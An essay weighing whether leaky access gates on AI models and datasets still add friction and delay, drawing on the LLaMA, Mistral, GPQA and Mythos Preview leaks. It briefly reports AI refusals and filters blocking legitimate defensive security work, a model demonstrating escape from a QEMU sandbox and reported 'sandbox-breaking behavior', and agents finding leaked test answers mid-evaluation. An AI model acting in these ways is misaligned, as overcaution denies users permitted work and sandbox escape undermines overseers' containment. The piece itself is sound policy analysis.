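# Do leaky access gates on AI models and datasets still buy friction and delay?

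## What is an access gate, and what counts as a leak?

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that a computer combines with a user's input to produce an answer. Developers usually either publish this file, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify, or keep it on their own servers and let the public send it questions. They restrict some models and datasets to people they have approved, because the material could help someone break into computer networks, for example, or work with a dangerous virus. An access gate is any rule or technical control that restricts access in this way.

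Gates leak when an approved user passes the files on or an outsider gets hold of a login. How bad a leak is depends largely on what approved users were given, which varies by type of gate.

### Four kinds of gate

The weakest gate is the click-through licence. Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and datasets for download, offers one as a standard setting. According to *Gated datasets*, a page of its documentation, people who want the data must share their contact details and accept the owner's terms, and by default the site approves their requests automatically. Owners can also ask for other details, such as the applicant's employer or country. Approved users can download a complete copy. The owner gets a list of their names and, according to Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, can remove anyone from it at any time. Removing people blocks their future downloads but doesn't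 delete copies they already have, and the owner can't see what they do with those copies.

Owners who want more control can review requests manually and approve each applicant themselves. Meta did this for LLaMA, its language model of February 2023, whose weights leaked about a week after the company began taking requests, as Brammer reports in *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (2023). An approved applicant gets the same full copy as under a click-through licence, so manual review only adds protection before the download, when the owner can refuse and the applicant has to wait. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user complained that requests for several later Llama models had sat unanswered, and a reply suggested looking for ungated re-uploads. This is a single anecdote about general-purpose models, but the wait was a nuisance and the user needed only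 one forum post to learn a way around it. Brammer rates gated downloads as better than no controls, but expects them to have limited power to prevent misuse.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) reviewed ways a developer might keep some control over a file after handing it over: licence keys that expire, weights that work well only with a secret key, and models whose performance collapses if anyone alters them. He called the effort "an uphill struggle" because the software runs on someone else's computer, and he preferred that developers keep the file.

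A model, Shevlane pointed out, is two things at once. It is information, which people can inspect, copy and share, and it is a tool, which people can put to work. A developer who publishes the file gives away both. A developer who keeps the file on a server and answers queries over a network lends out the tool alone, much as a keycard opens certain rooms of a building. Structured access is Shevlane's name for controlled arrangements of this sort. They need use controls, which settle who may use the system and for what, and they need controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from altering the system or rebuilding it. Without the controls on modification the use controls are worth little, since a user could retrain the model until it no longer refused anything. (Brammer uses the phrase differently, for the gradual opening of more parts of a model over time.)

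The third kind of gate, a vetted programme that serves the model over a network, puts this idea into practice. OpenAI runs one for computer security called Trusted Access for Cyber. Applicants describe their organisation and intended work, and OpenAI reviews the request. A purchase does not guarantee approval. In June 2026 the company listed three levels: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with safeguards adjusted for verified defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for authorised attack testing that required stronger verification. A similar programme covers GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology research. A subscription alone does not give access to it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

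The approved customer here holds credentials: an organisation ID, keys and user accounts. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, the contract for the security programme, forbids customers to share or sell that access and requires them to report any suspected unauthorised use at once. OpenAI may suspend or end a customer's access at its sole discretion, without a refund. By default, OpenAI does not grant "zero data retention", under which the provider keeps no record of what customers send, so it should normally have records to examine when it suspects abuse.

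The developer has this degree of control because every query passes through its server, where it can log the query, filter the request or the answer, cap the number of requests and shut a user out. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures*, a 2024 work on standards for general-purpose AI, treats structured access as a risk-management measure largely for this reason, and adds that human reviewers can supplement the automatic filters.

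At the most restrictive end, the developer releases nothing. Brammer's examples from 2023 were DeepMind's Gopher and Google's Imagen, and she notes that some developers restrict a model even within their own organisation. Since no outsider has access, the developer has only its own staff and servers to monitor and only staff access to revoke. The model could leak only through theft or an insider. But outside researchers and defenders cannot use the model either.

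### Copy leaks, access leaks and equivalents

In a copy leak, an unapproved copy of the files becomes available, and nobody can recall it. Shevlane made the general point that people who share information cannot later take it back, and that whoever receives it can pass it on. A hosting site can delete re-uploads, which makes the copy harder to find but doesn't remove it from private disks. The developer also can't monitor how the copy is used, since someone who runs it at home leaves no trace in the developer's logs.

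In an access leak, unapproved people use a model that stays on the servers of the developer or a partner. A reported intrusion in April 2026 involving Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, seems to have been an access leak. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the intrusion had gone beyond a contractor's systems, according to The Next Web. A developer can end an access leak by cancelling a key or closing an account, because the intruder never had a copy of the model.

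This kind of leak is only partly reversible. The developer has to notice the intruder first, and cancelling a login doesn't undo what the intruder has already done with the model. Attack code that someone produced on Monday still runs after the developer closes the account on Tuesday. An intruder might also save enough of the model's answers to train an imitation on them. Shevlane discusses this as model stealing and suggests query quotas as one check against it.

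An equivalent is a separately built model or dataset with about the same hazardous capability, available without the gate. Making one involves no breach, so better security on the original would not prevent it. To a misuser, it may be just as good as a leaked copy. Developers can speed up its arrival without releasing a model, because a technical paper shows that a capability is possible and may save others much of the effort of reproducing it. Brammer, drawing on earlier work by Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, places those who gain most from such papers in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to have discovered it independently. An imitation trained on a gated model's answers falls between the categories, because its builder never held the original file but could not have made the imitation without getting answers through the gate.

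When a dangerous capability appears in public a year after a developer restricted it, we can infer little about the gate from that alone. Someone may have copied the files, or another team may have developed the same capability itself.

### When the leaked material is a test

Datasets add a complication because some of the hazardous ones are tests. Evaluators ask a model expert questions and score its answers to find out whether it could help someone misuse biology. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two such tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions, 107 of them text-only, on laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. It excludes explicitly hazardous material. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test concentrates on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. Researchers guard such questions. For example, participants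 in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study that used both tests, agreed not to share the questions outside the study.

One harm from a leak is that the questions and answers may inform someone intent on misuse. Experts' advice on why a procedure goes wrong is the sort of practical knowledge a beginner lacks. It is hard to say how much a hundred or so questions would help, and that must depend on what the test's makers left out.

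The other harm can occur without anyone misusing the data. Developers train models on text that automatic programs, known as crawlers, collect from the internet. If that text includes a test and its answers, a later model may score well from memory, and its score is no longer evidence of what it can do. Evaluators using a hazard test then can't tell a dangerous model from one that has merely been trained on the answers. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a strict rule that if crawlers can reach the data, evaluators should assume the test is compromised. It cites BIG-Bench, a large public set of tests, which OpenAI found too compromised to use.

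Models that search the web during a test may also find a page with both the question and its answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) calls an evaluation "fundamentally invalid" when this happens. A gate helps against this only while no copy of the test is reachable online. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways in which answers or their substance reach a model, and argues that keeping the test set private prevents only one. For example, if experts wrote the questions from published papers, a model may have trained on those papers.

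The two harms also have different remedies. Jacovi and colleagues recommend that researchers upload test data in encrypted form with the key beside it, which keeps a crawler from reading the text but doesn't stop a person who wants to. Conversely, one misuser with a private copy may learn from it without spoiling the test for anyone. Evaluators can replace a spoiled set with new questions, but this doesn't undo what a reader has learned from the old ones.

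### Who meets the gate

Misusers differ in how hard they will try to get the material. A casual misuser would misuse it if it were easy to get but gives up at a modest obstacle. A determined misuser has the motive and skill to look for a way around obstacles. These are the ends of a range, and the same person may be casual about one thing and determined about another.

Friction is the effort, skill, cost or risk that a gate adds for someone who wants the material without approval. Delay is the time between the material's existence and its availability to people who were never approved. A gate can produce one with very little of the other. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot model that its makers at Microsoft published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Determined users found substitute code online. The omission added some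 friction, but it was a poor filter because it selected for persistence rather than good intentions. Shevlane allows that people willing to go to such trouble may on average be more responsible users, but still calls the method imprecise and insecure.

Some obstacles to using a model exist with or without a gate. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release (whether a developer makes something available) from access (whether people can use it in practice). It divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces and the skill to do without them) and utility (whether the system does what a given user needs, in a language that user speaks). Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model, but the paper reports that running it on one's own hardware took at least eight specialised chips, at an upfront cost of $200,000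 or more. This barrier is uneven, because renting machines is often easier than buying them and smaller models derived from large ones can run on a personal computer. The paper also notes that "layperson attackers" cannot mount sophisticated attacks without first learning more, and that a well-designed interface reduces how much they have to learn.

How much a leak helps a misuser depends on what else they need to use the leaked material. If a copy of a very large model leaks, a casual misuser still has to pay for hardware to run it, at least until somebody offers the model through a convenient website. A leaked login to a hosted model gives them access to the developer's hardware and interface. Someone with a leaked set of text questions only has to read them.

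Security theatre is a measure that makes people feel safer without reducing the risk. A gate that reduces the risk even slightly is therefore not theatre, no matter how much its owner oversells it.

Critics of leaky gates say the term fits because the people most able to do harm are also the most able to get around them. They think the gates mainly burden honest users, while the developer gets credit for caution.

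Defenders of gates reply that many would-be misusers are not so determined, and that even a temporary restriction gives others time to prepare and sets expectations for the field. They do not claim that gates stop all misuse. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the current application form for its security programme, says that vetting will not prevent all misuse but that, together with other safeguards, it meaningfully reduces the risk.

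## How soon do gated AI models and datasets leak?

The best-known leaks were quick. Unapproved copies of LLaMA appeared a week after Meta began taking applications, and a group of outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. But quick leaks get more news coverage than slow ones, and gates that hold get none, so these cases probably aren't typical.

| Material | Gate | Who had approved access | Time to leak | Kind of leak | Response | Reported use |
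|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (2023) | Download after manual review | Approved researchers, number unpublished | 7 days at most | Copy | Takedown requests from the third day | Hobby and research projects |
| Mistral prototype (2024) | Download for early customers | Number unpublished | About 4 months at most | Copy | Public acknowledgement | Hobby projects |
| GPQA test questions (2023) | Click-through licence | Anyone who accepts the terms | 21 months at most | Copy | None widely reported | AI agents found answers during tests |
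| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Vetted programme on a server | About 40 companies, plus contractors | Same day | Access | Investigation | Simple websites |

### LLaMA, February and March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It published the code for running them but sent the weights only to applicants it approved case by case, from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories. The licence prohibited commercial use. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times its size, on most standard language tests. The weights appealed to people who had no hope of approval because the models were capable and small enough to run on fairly modest hardware.

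On 3 March, seven days after the announcement, someone put the weights on a file-sharing network, and a link spread from an internet forum through online AI communities. The leak must have come less than seven days after the first approved download, because applicants had to wait for an answer. Meta hasn't said how many people had a copy by then.

The same day, a user filed a formal suggestion that Meta add the leaked link to its documentation. Another suggestion followed on 4 March, with links to copies on Hugging Face. On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to remove those copies, calling them unauthorised distribution, and Hugging Face complied. On 20 March Meta sent a copyright complaint to GitHub, a code-sharing site, about a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. GitHub removed the script the next day.

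Meta took three days to begin clearing the best-known hosting site and seventeen to target the script. Its requests presumably made the files somewhat harder to find for people who looked later and knew only the obvious places. But a file-sharing network of this kind has no central host that can delete a file for everyone.

Some commentators expected the leak to produce more sophisticated spam. Others were pleased that the smaller versions could run cheaply and predicted a burst of research. The second prediction is easier to check. Hobbyists soon had LLaMA running on ordinary laptops, and a Stanford group published Alpaca, an inexpensive recipe for turning the smallest version into an assistant comparable to one of OpenAI's models. Alpaca is weak evidence of the leak's effect, though, because university researchers were the people Meta was approving for access.

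No serious attack traced to the leaked files has become widely known. This offers only limited reassurance, because Meta couldn't see what people did with private copies and spam victims couldn't tell which model wrote the messages they received.

Meta released the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for wide use on 18 July 2023. Even if nobody had leaked LLaMA, the gate would therefore have kept a model of roughly this kind from the wider public for less than five months, or even less if another developer had published an equivalent sooner.

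### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it on servers, for use by selected companies under a programme called Project Glasswing, which was meant to give them time to fix security flaws before attackers could exploit them. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since.

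An Anthropic spokesperson told Agence France-Presse that the company was investigating a claim of unauthorised access to its Mythos model "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (*Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, Daily Sabah, 2026). Anthropic uses a small number of such vendors to help develop its models.

The leak is usually explained by the number of people who had access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, chief information security officer at the security company Contrast Security, who thought a leak was bound to happen because Anthropic had given access to about 40 companies, and thousands of people inside them probably had it.

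The arithmetic behind his argument is sound. Suppose that each of 5,000 people has one chance in 10,000 of letting an outsider in, and that their lapses are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5000, or about 39 per cent. With 50 people it is about half of one per cent. (The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the chance per person.)

But the reported route ran through a firm that helped Anthropic build its models, not through the 40 companies, so vetting those customers more strictly or admitting fewer of them would not have closed it. A count of the people with access to a gated model has to include the developer's suppliers.

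The group apparently did nothing harmful. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, they used Mythos for tasks such as building simple websites. The source also claimed the group could reach several other unreleased Anthropic models.

Nearly everything public about the incident goes back to Bloomberg's one unnamed source and the material that Bloomberg saw. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that screenshots and a live demonstration backed up the central claim. This is good evidence that the group could use the model in April, but much weaker evidence about what they had done in the previous two weeks, because people who have broken a company's rules have a reason to describe their conduct as harmless. The claim about other unreleased models has even less support. If it is true, outsiders had reached models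 that Anthropic had not offered to any customer.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a final account of its investigation since its first statements in April, and the April reports don't give the date the group lost access. Bloomberg reported that the use was continuing, so the leak lasted at least two weeks. Anthropic's statement referred to "a report" of unauthorised access, which suggests but doesn't prove that the company learned of the problem from journalists.

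A later episode shows how quickly a developer can cut off a hosted model once it decides to. On 12 June, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and the company disabled commercial access within hours, although some American partners kept theirs. Meta could not cut off access this way in March 2023. But ordinary customers and international teams were still locked out of Anthropic's model ten days later. A developer that can't tell an intruder from an approved user can always shut out everyone, but that includes the people the programme was meant to help.

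### Shorter cases

In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model that hobbyists soon suspected came from Mistral, a French developer. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The files were a compressed and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had trained from Llama 2. Mensch said the training finished on 27 September 2023, the day Mistral released its first public model. The customer therefore had the files for at most about four months before the leak, and possibly much less.

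Mistral responded mildly. Mensch suggested publicly that the uploader might credit the company, and hobbyists went on running and modifying the model. The watermark may have helped Mistral identify the source. Unlike the LLaMA copies, Mistral's had gone to business customers with a commercial relationship to protect, but one enthusiastic employee still leaked the model.

Test questions leak too. GPQA, introduced in November 2023, is a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its makers distribute it in a password-protected archive and behind a click-through licence, and ask users not to post the questions in plain text. In August 2025, researchers at Scale AI, a data company, reported that on about 3 per cent of questions across three tests, including GPQA, AI agents with web search had found copies of the test sets with the answers attached.

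GPQA took at most twenty-one months to leak, since the copies may have been online long before anyone noticed an agent reading them. A researcher can undo the protection without bad intentions by reformatting the test for new software and uploading the result for colleagues. Because GPQA tests general scientific ability, a leak mostly makes its scores less meaningful. Sharing a set of questions about pathogens in the same way would be more worrying.

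Keeping a model on a server doesn't rule out a copy leak either. In October 2022, intruders took software and model files from NovelAI, a subscription service, within days of the launch of its image generator, and the files then circulated online. NovelAI sold access to anyone who paid, without vetting them, but vetting would not have stopped the theft because the intruders bypassed customer accounts.

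### Gates with no known public leak

Other gates have held, as far as the public record shows. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, a restricted model for security work, came out about a week after Mythos, according to Tech Brew's *random discord group got anthropic mythos before cisa* (2026). By early October it had gone almost six months without a widely reported leak. Its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, has had no widely reported leak either, though over a shorter period, nor has GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's biology model.

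Mythos Preview belongs partly in this group. Outsiders got past its gate and used the model on the first day, but the gate has apparently stopped them from copying the weights, since no public copy has surfaced in six months.

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up, set AI agents to break into Anthropic. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that they got in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours. They reached personnel, sales and IT data. Anthropic said that they didn't reach source code or model weights, that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. This is Anthropic's own account, and Cathedral's agents may not have tried hard for the weights. Still, the incident gives some indication that Anthropic's defences work in layers, since intruders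 inside the business network evidently did not have the models within easy reach.

Neither the Virology Capabilities Test nor the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, both hazardous test sets, has had a widely reported public leak. Many evaluators need such questions, and a set of text-only questions is small enough to email, so one might have expected a copy to leak by now. Perhaps the people who use these tests are unusually careful, few outsiders want the tests, or a copy is circulating privately.

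DeepMind described its Gopher model in December 2021 but never released it, and no public copy has appeared in the nearly five years since. A model faces most of its risk of theft while it is new and hard to replace. Far better open-weight models have been free to download for years, so there is almost no incentive left to steal Gopher. Its later years without a leak are therefore weak evidence of how well the gate would protect a model people still wanted.

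### What goes unreported

The list of known leaks therefore omits thefts that nobody noticed or disclosed, which makes gates look more effective than they are. It also omits most of the gates where nothing happened, which makes them look less effective.

Lindner thinks the first omission is large. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online group could reach Mythos, then China already had. Tech Brew says more cautiously that other groups may have extracted something valuable without anyone finding out. The group succeeded in good part because one member happened to work for a contractor already. Lindner's inference would be strong if the group had succeeded through skill, since a state's intelligence service has much more of it. A state could plant or recruit somebody in a similar position, and may have done so, but the April incident doesn't show that it did.

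Anthropic warned in its October 2026 prospectus that states might try to steal its models, that someone might take a job there under a false identity and that outsiders might pressure employees, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list risks in a prospectus so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned. The list isn't evidence that any of these things has happened.

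The importance of unreported thefts depends on whom the gate is meant to stop. Casual misusers need a copy that is easy to find, and journalists and developers can find such a copy too, so the public record is probably close to complete for copy leaks that reach casual misusers. A spy who steals the weights and tells nobody does not make them available to this group. The public record is nearly useless for tracking leaks to determined misusers with the resources of a state.

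Access leaks are harder to count than leaks of model weights, even when the intruders are amateurs. People secretly using a hosted model have good reason to keep quiet, because they lose access as soon as the developer finds out, whereas someone who posts a model's weights online loses nothing when others find out. The Mythos group became public because a person familiar with it talked to a reporter, and other groups may well have gone unreported.

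Famous models also attract false reports. In June 2026 a claim spread that Mythos had breached classified systems of the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service. According to IBTimes UK, the remark behind the claim was about an authorised test on government networks. A hurried count of "Mythos breaches" might have included this story, even though it wasn't about a leak of the model.

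An average leak time based only on gates that have already leaked is too short, because it leaves out the gates that are still holding. If a gate has held for six months, we know only that it will take longer than six months to leak, if it leaks at all. Statisticians call such unfinished observations censored, and they usually account for them by counting the months each gate held as well as the leaks. Nobody seems to have compiled such a count for AI models. It would need a list of every gated release, including those that drew little attention, with the dates when each gate opened and when it leaked or the developer removed it.

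### Leak times by kind of gate

There are too few cases to give more than a rough range of leak times for each kind of gate, and these ranges cover only gates that leaked.

A click-through licence adds some friction but essentially no delay, because a misuser willing to fill in a form can usually get the files within minutes. The time to a leak therefore hardly matters, though the GPQA case suggests that ungated copies turn up within two years, perhaps much sooner.

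Files available for download after manual review have taken from a few days to about four months to leak. LLaMA is probably near the fast end, because the model was famous, useful and small enough to run, and Meta was approving strangers. A model that attracts less interest and is shared with only a dozen known laboratories might stay private for years, and we would be unlikely to hear about it. But if many people want a model, its developer would be unwise to plan on it staying private for more than a few weeks.

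For models that vetted users reach through a server, unapproved access and leaked copies need separate estimates. The only well-documented access leak began on the first day, so it seems sensible to assume that a few unapproved people may be using a prominent hosted model from the start. The vetted models of 2026 have gone up to six months without a public copy, which is encouraging, but we can infer little from it about the risk over a year or two. The NovelAI case shows that copies can leak within days where security is weak.

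For models that a developer keeps entirely to itself, the public evidence consists of one unconfirmed claim of access to unreleased Anthropic models and several years with no publicly reported leaks of older models such as Gopher. That isn't enough to estimate how long a determined thief would take to get a new and valuable model.

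## Why do critics call leaky gates security theatre?

Most people who argued against gates in 2026 work in computer security, and many were reacting to Anthropic. In June the company released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 was for approved organisations, and Fable 5, which was for the public, blocked many requests about hacking and biology. Days later, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw both from customers until officials lifted the order.

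Critics often mix complaints about access gates with complaints about guardrails, which are filters or trained behaviours that make a model refuse certain requests. The two are connected, because joining a vetted programme is often a professional's only way to get fewer refusals. But we learn little about the gate when a guardrail fails or annoys people.

### One public copy is enough

Copying a file takes almost no effort, so a gate that has kept out a thousand people can fail for good when one approved user posts the files. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that access controls "fall apart once models become widely available", and that even a gated model can leak or be rebuilt by someone else. The developer then can't update the safeguards on copies that other people hold. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026)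 says he thinks model weights are more like encryption than like centrifuges. He argues that export controls work reasonably well on physical goods that officials can trace, but that the attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s failed because encryption was code.

Defenders of gates reply that a copy does harm only if someone finds it, trusts it, runs it and gets useful work out of it, and some people will drop out at each step. A stranger's upload may be a fake or carry malware, and a large model needs expensive hardware. Schneier (2026) points out in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* that the model is also much better at hacking inside a "harness", the ordinary software that gives it tools and connects its steps.

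These obstacles shrink, though. Gomes cites Stanford figures showing that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. So a leaked copy that only a specialist can use this year may be easy for a hobbyist to use in two years.

The argument also applies only to copy leaks, and not to access leaks such as the one involving Mythos Preview in April.

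Even Zhuo and colleagues want gates. They propose that developers test each version of a hacking agent (a model that carries out an attack step by step) and assign it to a release tier based on its capability. The agents would attack only isolated replicas of real networks, and every action would be logged. Developers would then use the results to train separate agents that can only defend, and release those. For the attacking agents, the paper suggests controls that let only authorised users reach the most dangerous abilities. Zhuo and colleagues think gates are insufficient once a capability has spread, but not useless, and I don't think the free-copying argument supports a stronger conclusion.

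### Gates stop the people who matter least

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, observes that a skilled team with enough resources can already break into any organisation by traditional means. He also doubts that attackers will rely much on hosted models, where dedicated teams watch for abuse and block it. WWT complains in a company blog post, *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, that blanket refusals stop "little determined offense while reliably obstructing defense".

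Saxe's point about monitoring partly supports the case for gates. If attackers avoid the best hosted models because they would be monitored, and use models a few months behind instead, control over the hosted models already holds them back somewhat.

A case from June shows how much depends on who the attackers are. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) describes a report by the security firm OALABS Research on a young man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave the models vague instructions and let them work out the details. Investigators learned his name because he edited his CV on the hijacked server he was attacking from. The two models together flagged ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and none of these stopped him. Uren concludes that nobody can tell criminal hacking from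 authorised testing without knowing the user's intent, and that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle".

But this was a failure of guardrails. Both models were open to ordinary customers, so nobody had vetted him. Vetting is one way to get the context that Uren says is missing, and a man this careless would probably have struggled to pass as an established security firm. Uren's stronger point is that the man would no longer need to pass as one, because a free model on his own computer could now do the same work.

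The case also conflicts with the idea that only experts matter. Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* interviews Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and security chief at the security company Aisle. Asked to make the best case for gates before criticising them, she said the worry is growth in the number of people who can mount a sophisticated attack, not elite state hackers, who already have these abilities. Zhuo and colleagues likewise describe an attacker who wants money, is short of labour and tries thousands of targets, knowing that a few successes will pay for the failures. If most of the harm comes from many attacks of this kind, a gate that reduces the number of attackers or raises their costs has some value even if it never stops a state hacker.

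Biology may be different, because one competent person with a dangerous pathogen could do more harm than all the novices combined, and it isn't clear that novices get much help from a model. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (Provos, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Of those with access to leading models, 5.2 per cent completed the core workflow, against 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. If the groups were equal in size, that is four people against five, too few to reveal much about small differences. The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. If the result holds up, a gate that stops only novices prevents little biological harm, and a gate's value depends on whether it slows people who already have training.

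Even determined misusers have to work to get round obstacles. In the same newsletter, Uren defends police operations against criminal networks, even though one piece of malware was back within five months of a takedown and another within three. The criminals still had to spend time and effort rebuilding. The comparison suits hosted models much better than leaked files, because the developer of a hosted model can keep closing accounts.

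This argument shows that gates are not enough to stop determined misusers. For gates to be useless, casual misusers would also have to do almost no harm.

### The capability is already available elsewhere

In June, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led an open letter asking the US government to lift its order against Anthropic. The letter had 126 signatures, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting security flaws. They said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's less capable models and Kimi 2.7, an open-source Chinese model, could also do the code review that had alarmed officials.

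Provos reached a similar view from his own experiments. He reports that his open-source software used two other Anthropic models and GLM 5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, to reproduce findings like those of Mythos. GLM 5.2 then completed a demonstration escape from QEMU, a program meant to confine software inside a simulated computer. He thinks finding flaws is mainly a matter of orchestration, and that software that forms hypotheses, tests them and records the results can find flaws with any available model.

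A gate on a model or dataset prevents almost nothing if an ungated equivalent exists. Of the critics' arguments, only this one could show that a gate is useless, so it needs the most careful checking. An expert who builds his own tools and gets a result from a free model has shown that experts can do it, but not that the free model would do as much for the young man in Addis Ababa.

Some of the measured gaps between models are large. Activant Capital's *Cyber Risk is Going to Peak* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic asked its models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

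Other gaps are smaller. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 published flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3 per cent, so Mythos missed about 190 flaws and Opus about 340. We can't conclude that the gap narrowed between April and November, because writing an attack is a different task from finding a flaw. Anthropic ran both tests on its own models, and neither test included a model that anyone can download.

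Uren mentions an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from January. The model was competitive with leading closed models on structured security exercises but worse at discovering and exploiting flaws. So whether the capability was "already available" depended on the task.

Developers' statements don't settle the matter, since developers have their own interests. Provos notes that Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a watershed in April. After the June order, the company stressed that less capable models could reproduce the findings that had worried the government. Both statements may be true, because the June findings were mostly minor, known flaws, and finding those is a much easier test than finding new ones.

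Provos doesn't extend his conclusion to biology. He asked GLM 5.1 to design a yeast that makes caffeine, a harmless task that Anthropic's model refused to discuss. GLM's answer covered real difficulties, but its target was more than 100,000 times higher than published yields, and it mixed established methods with invented components without distinguishing them. This was only one question to one model, but it is a reason not to assume that a free model that can hack can also help in a laboratory.

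A gate may still be useful until an equivalent becomes available. *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* reports that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told WIRED in April that the world should prepare for these capabilities to be widely available "in 6, 12, 24 months". A critic who shows that an equivalent exists today has shown that the gate is useless for that capability from now on, but not that it was useless before.

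### Gates shut out legitimate defenders

When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first tried commercial models, but the guardrails blocked the work. According to Provos, they then ran GLM 5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours, without sending any stolen credentials to an outside company. SANS, a security training organisation, reported that Hugging Face has since joined OpenAI's trusted access programme. Hugging Face seems to be the kind of organisation these programmes are meant for, but it wasn't enrolled when it needed to analyse the attack.

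Baloo thinks restrictions hurt security teams far more than they hinder attackers. She told Help Net Security that defenders are short of time, people and tools, while attackers rarely worry about budgets or procurement rules. Small firms and public bodies, unlike large companies, can't hire more staff if they can't get a model. Small teams also maintain much of the software that everyone else depends on.

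Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for reporting security flaws, makes the same complaint in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She expects that most organisations that need AI's help will never qualify for Mythos. When Fable 5 returned after the June order, it passed suspicious requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic admitted that its new filters flagged more harmless coding and debugging than before. Moussouris points out that defenders do this kind of work every day.

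She and Baloo both compare this to the export controls of the 1990s. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition, so browsers shipped with weak encryption, and attackers took advantage. Moussouris later helped renegotiate international controls on intrusion software, the first version of which would have required an export licence for urgent exchanges between people responding to an attack. The comparison is a fair warning about badly drafted rules. But encryption mainly protects people, whereas a model that writes attacks can be used for attack or defence, and a vetted programme does give some defenders access to it.

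After a copy of the model leaks, a criminal can use the files at once, but a hospital's security team generally can't because the licence forbids it. The gate may then be keeping the model mainly from people who follow the rules. The obvious remedy is for the developer to open the model to defenders as soon as it learns of the leak, which loses none of the delay the gate has already caused.

Nobody outside the companies seems to know how many legitimate users the gates exclude. Project Glasswing had grown from about 40 companies to about 200 members by June. OpenAI said in April that its programme covered thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to The Standard's *OpenAI announces restricted-access cybersecurity model*. Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it refused or how long people waited.

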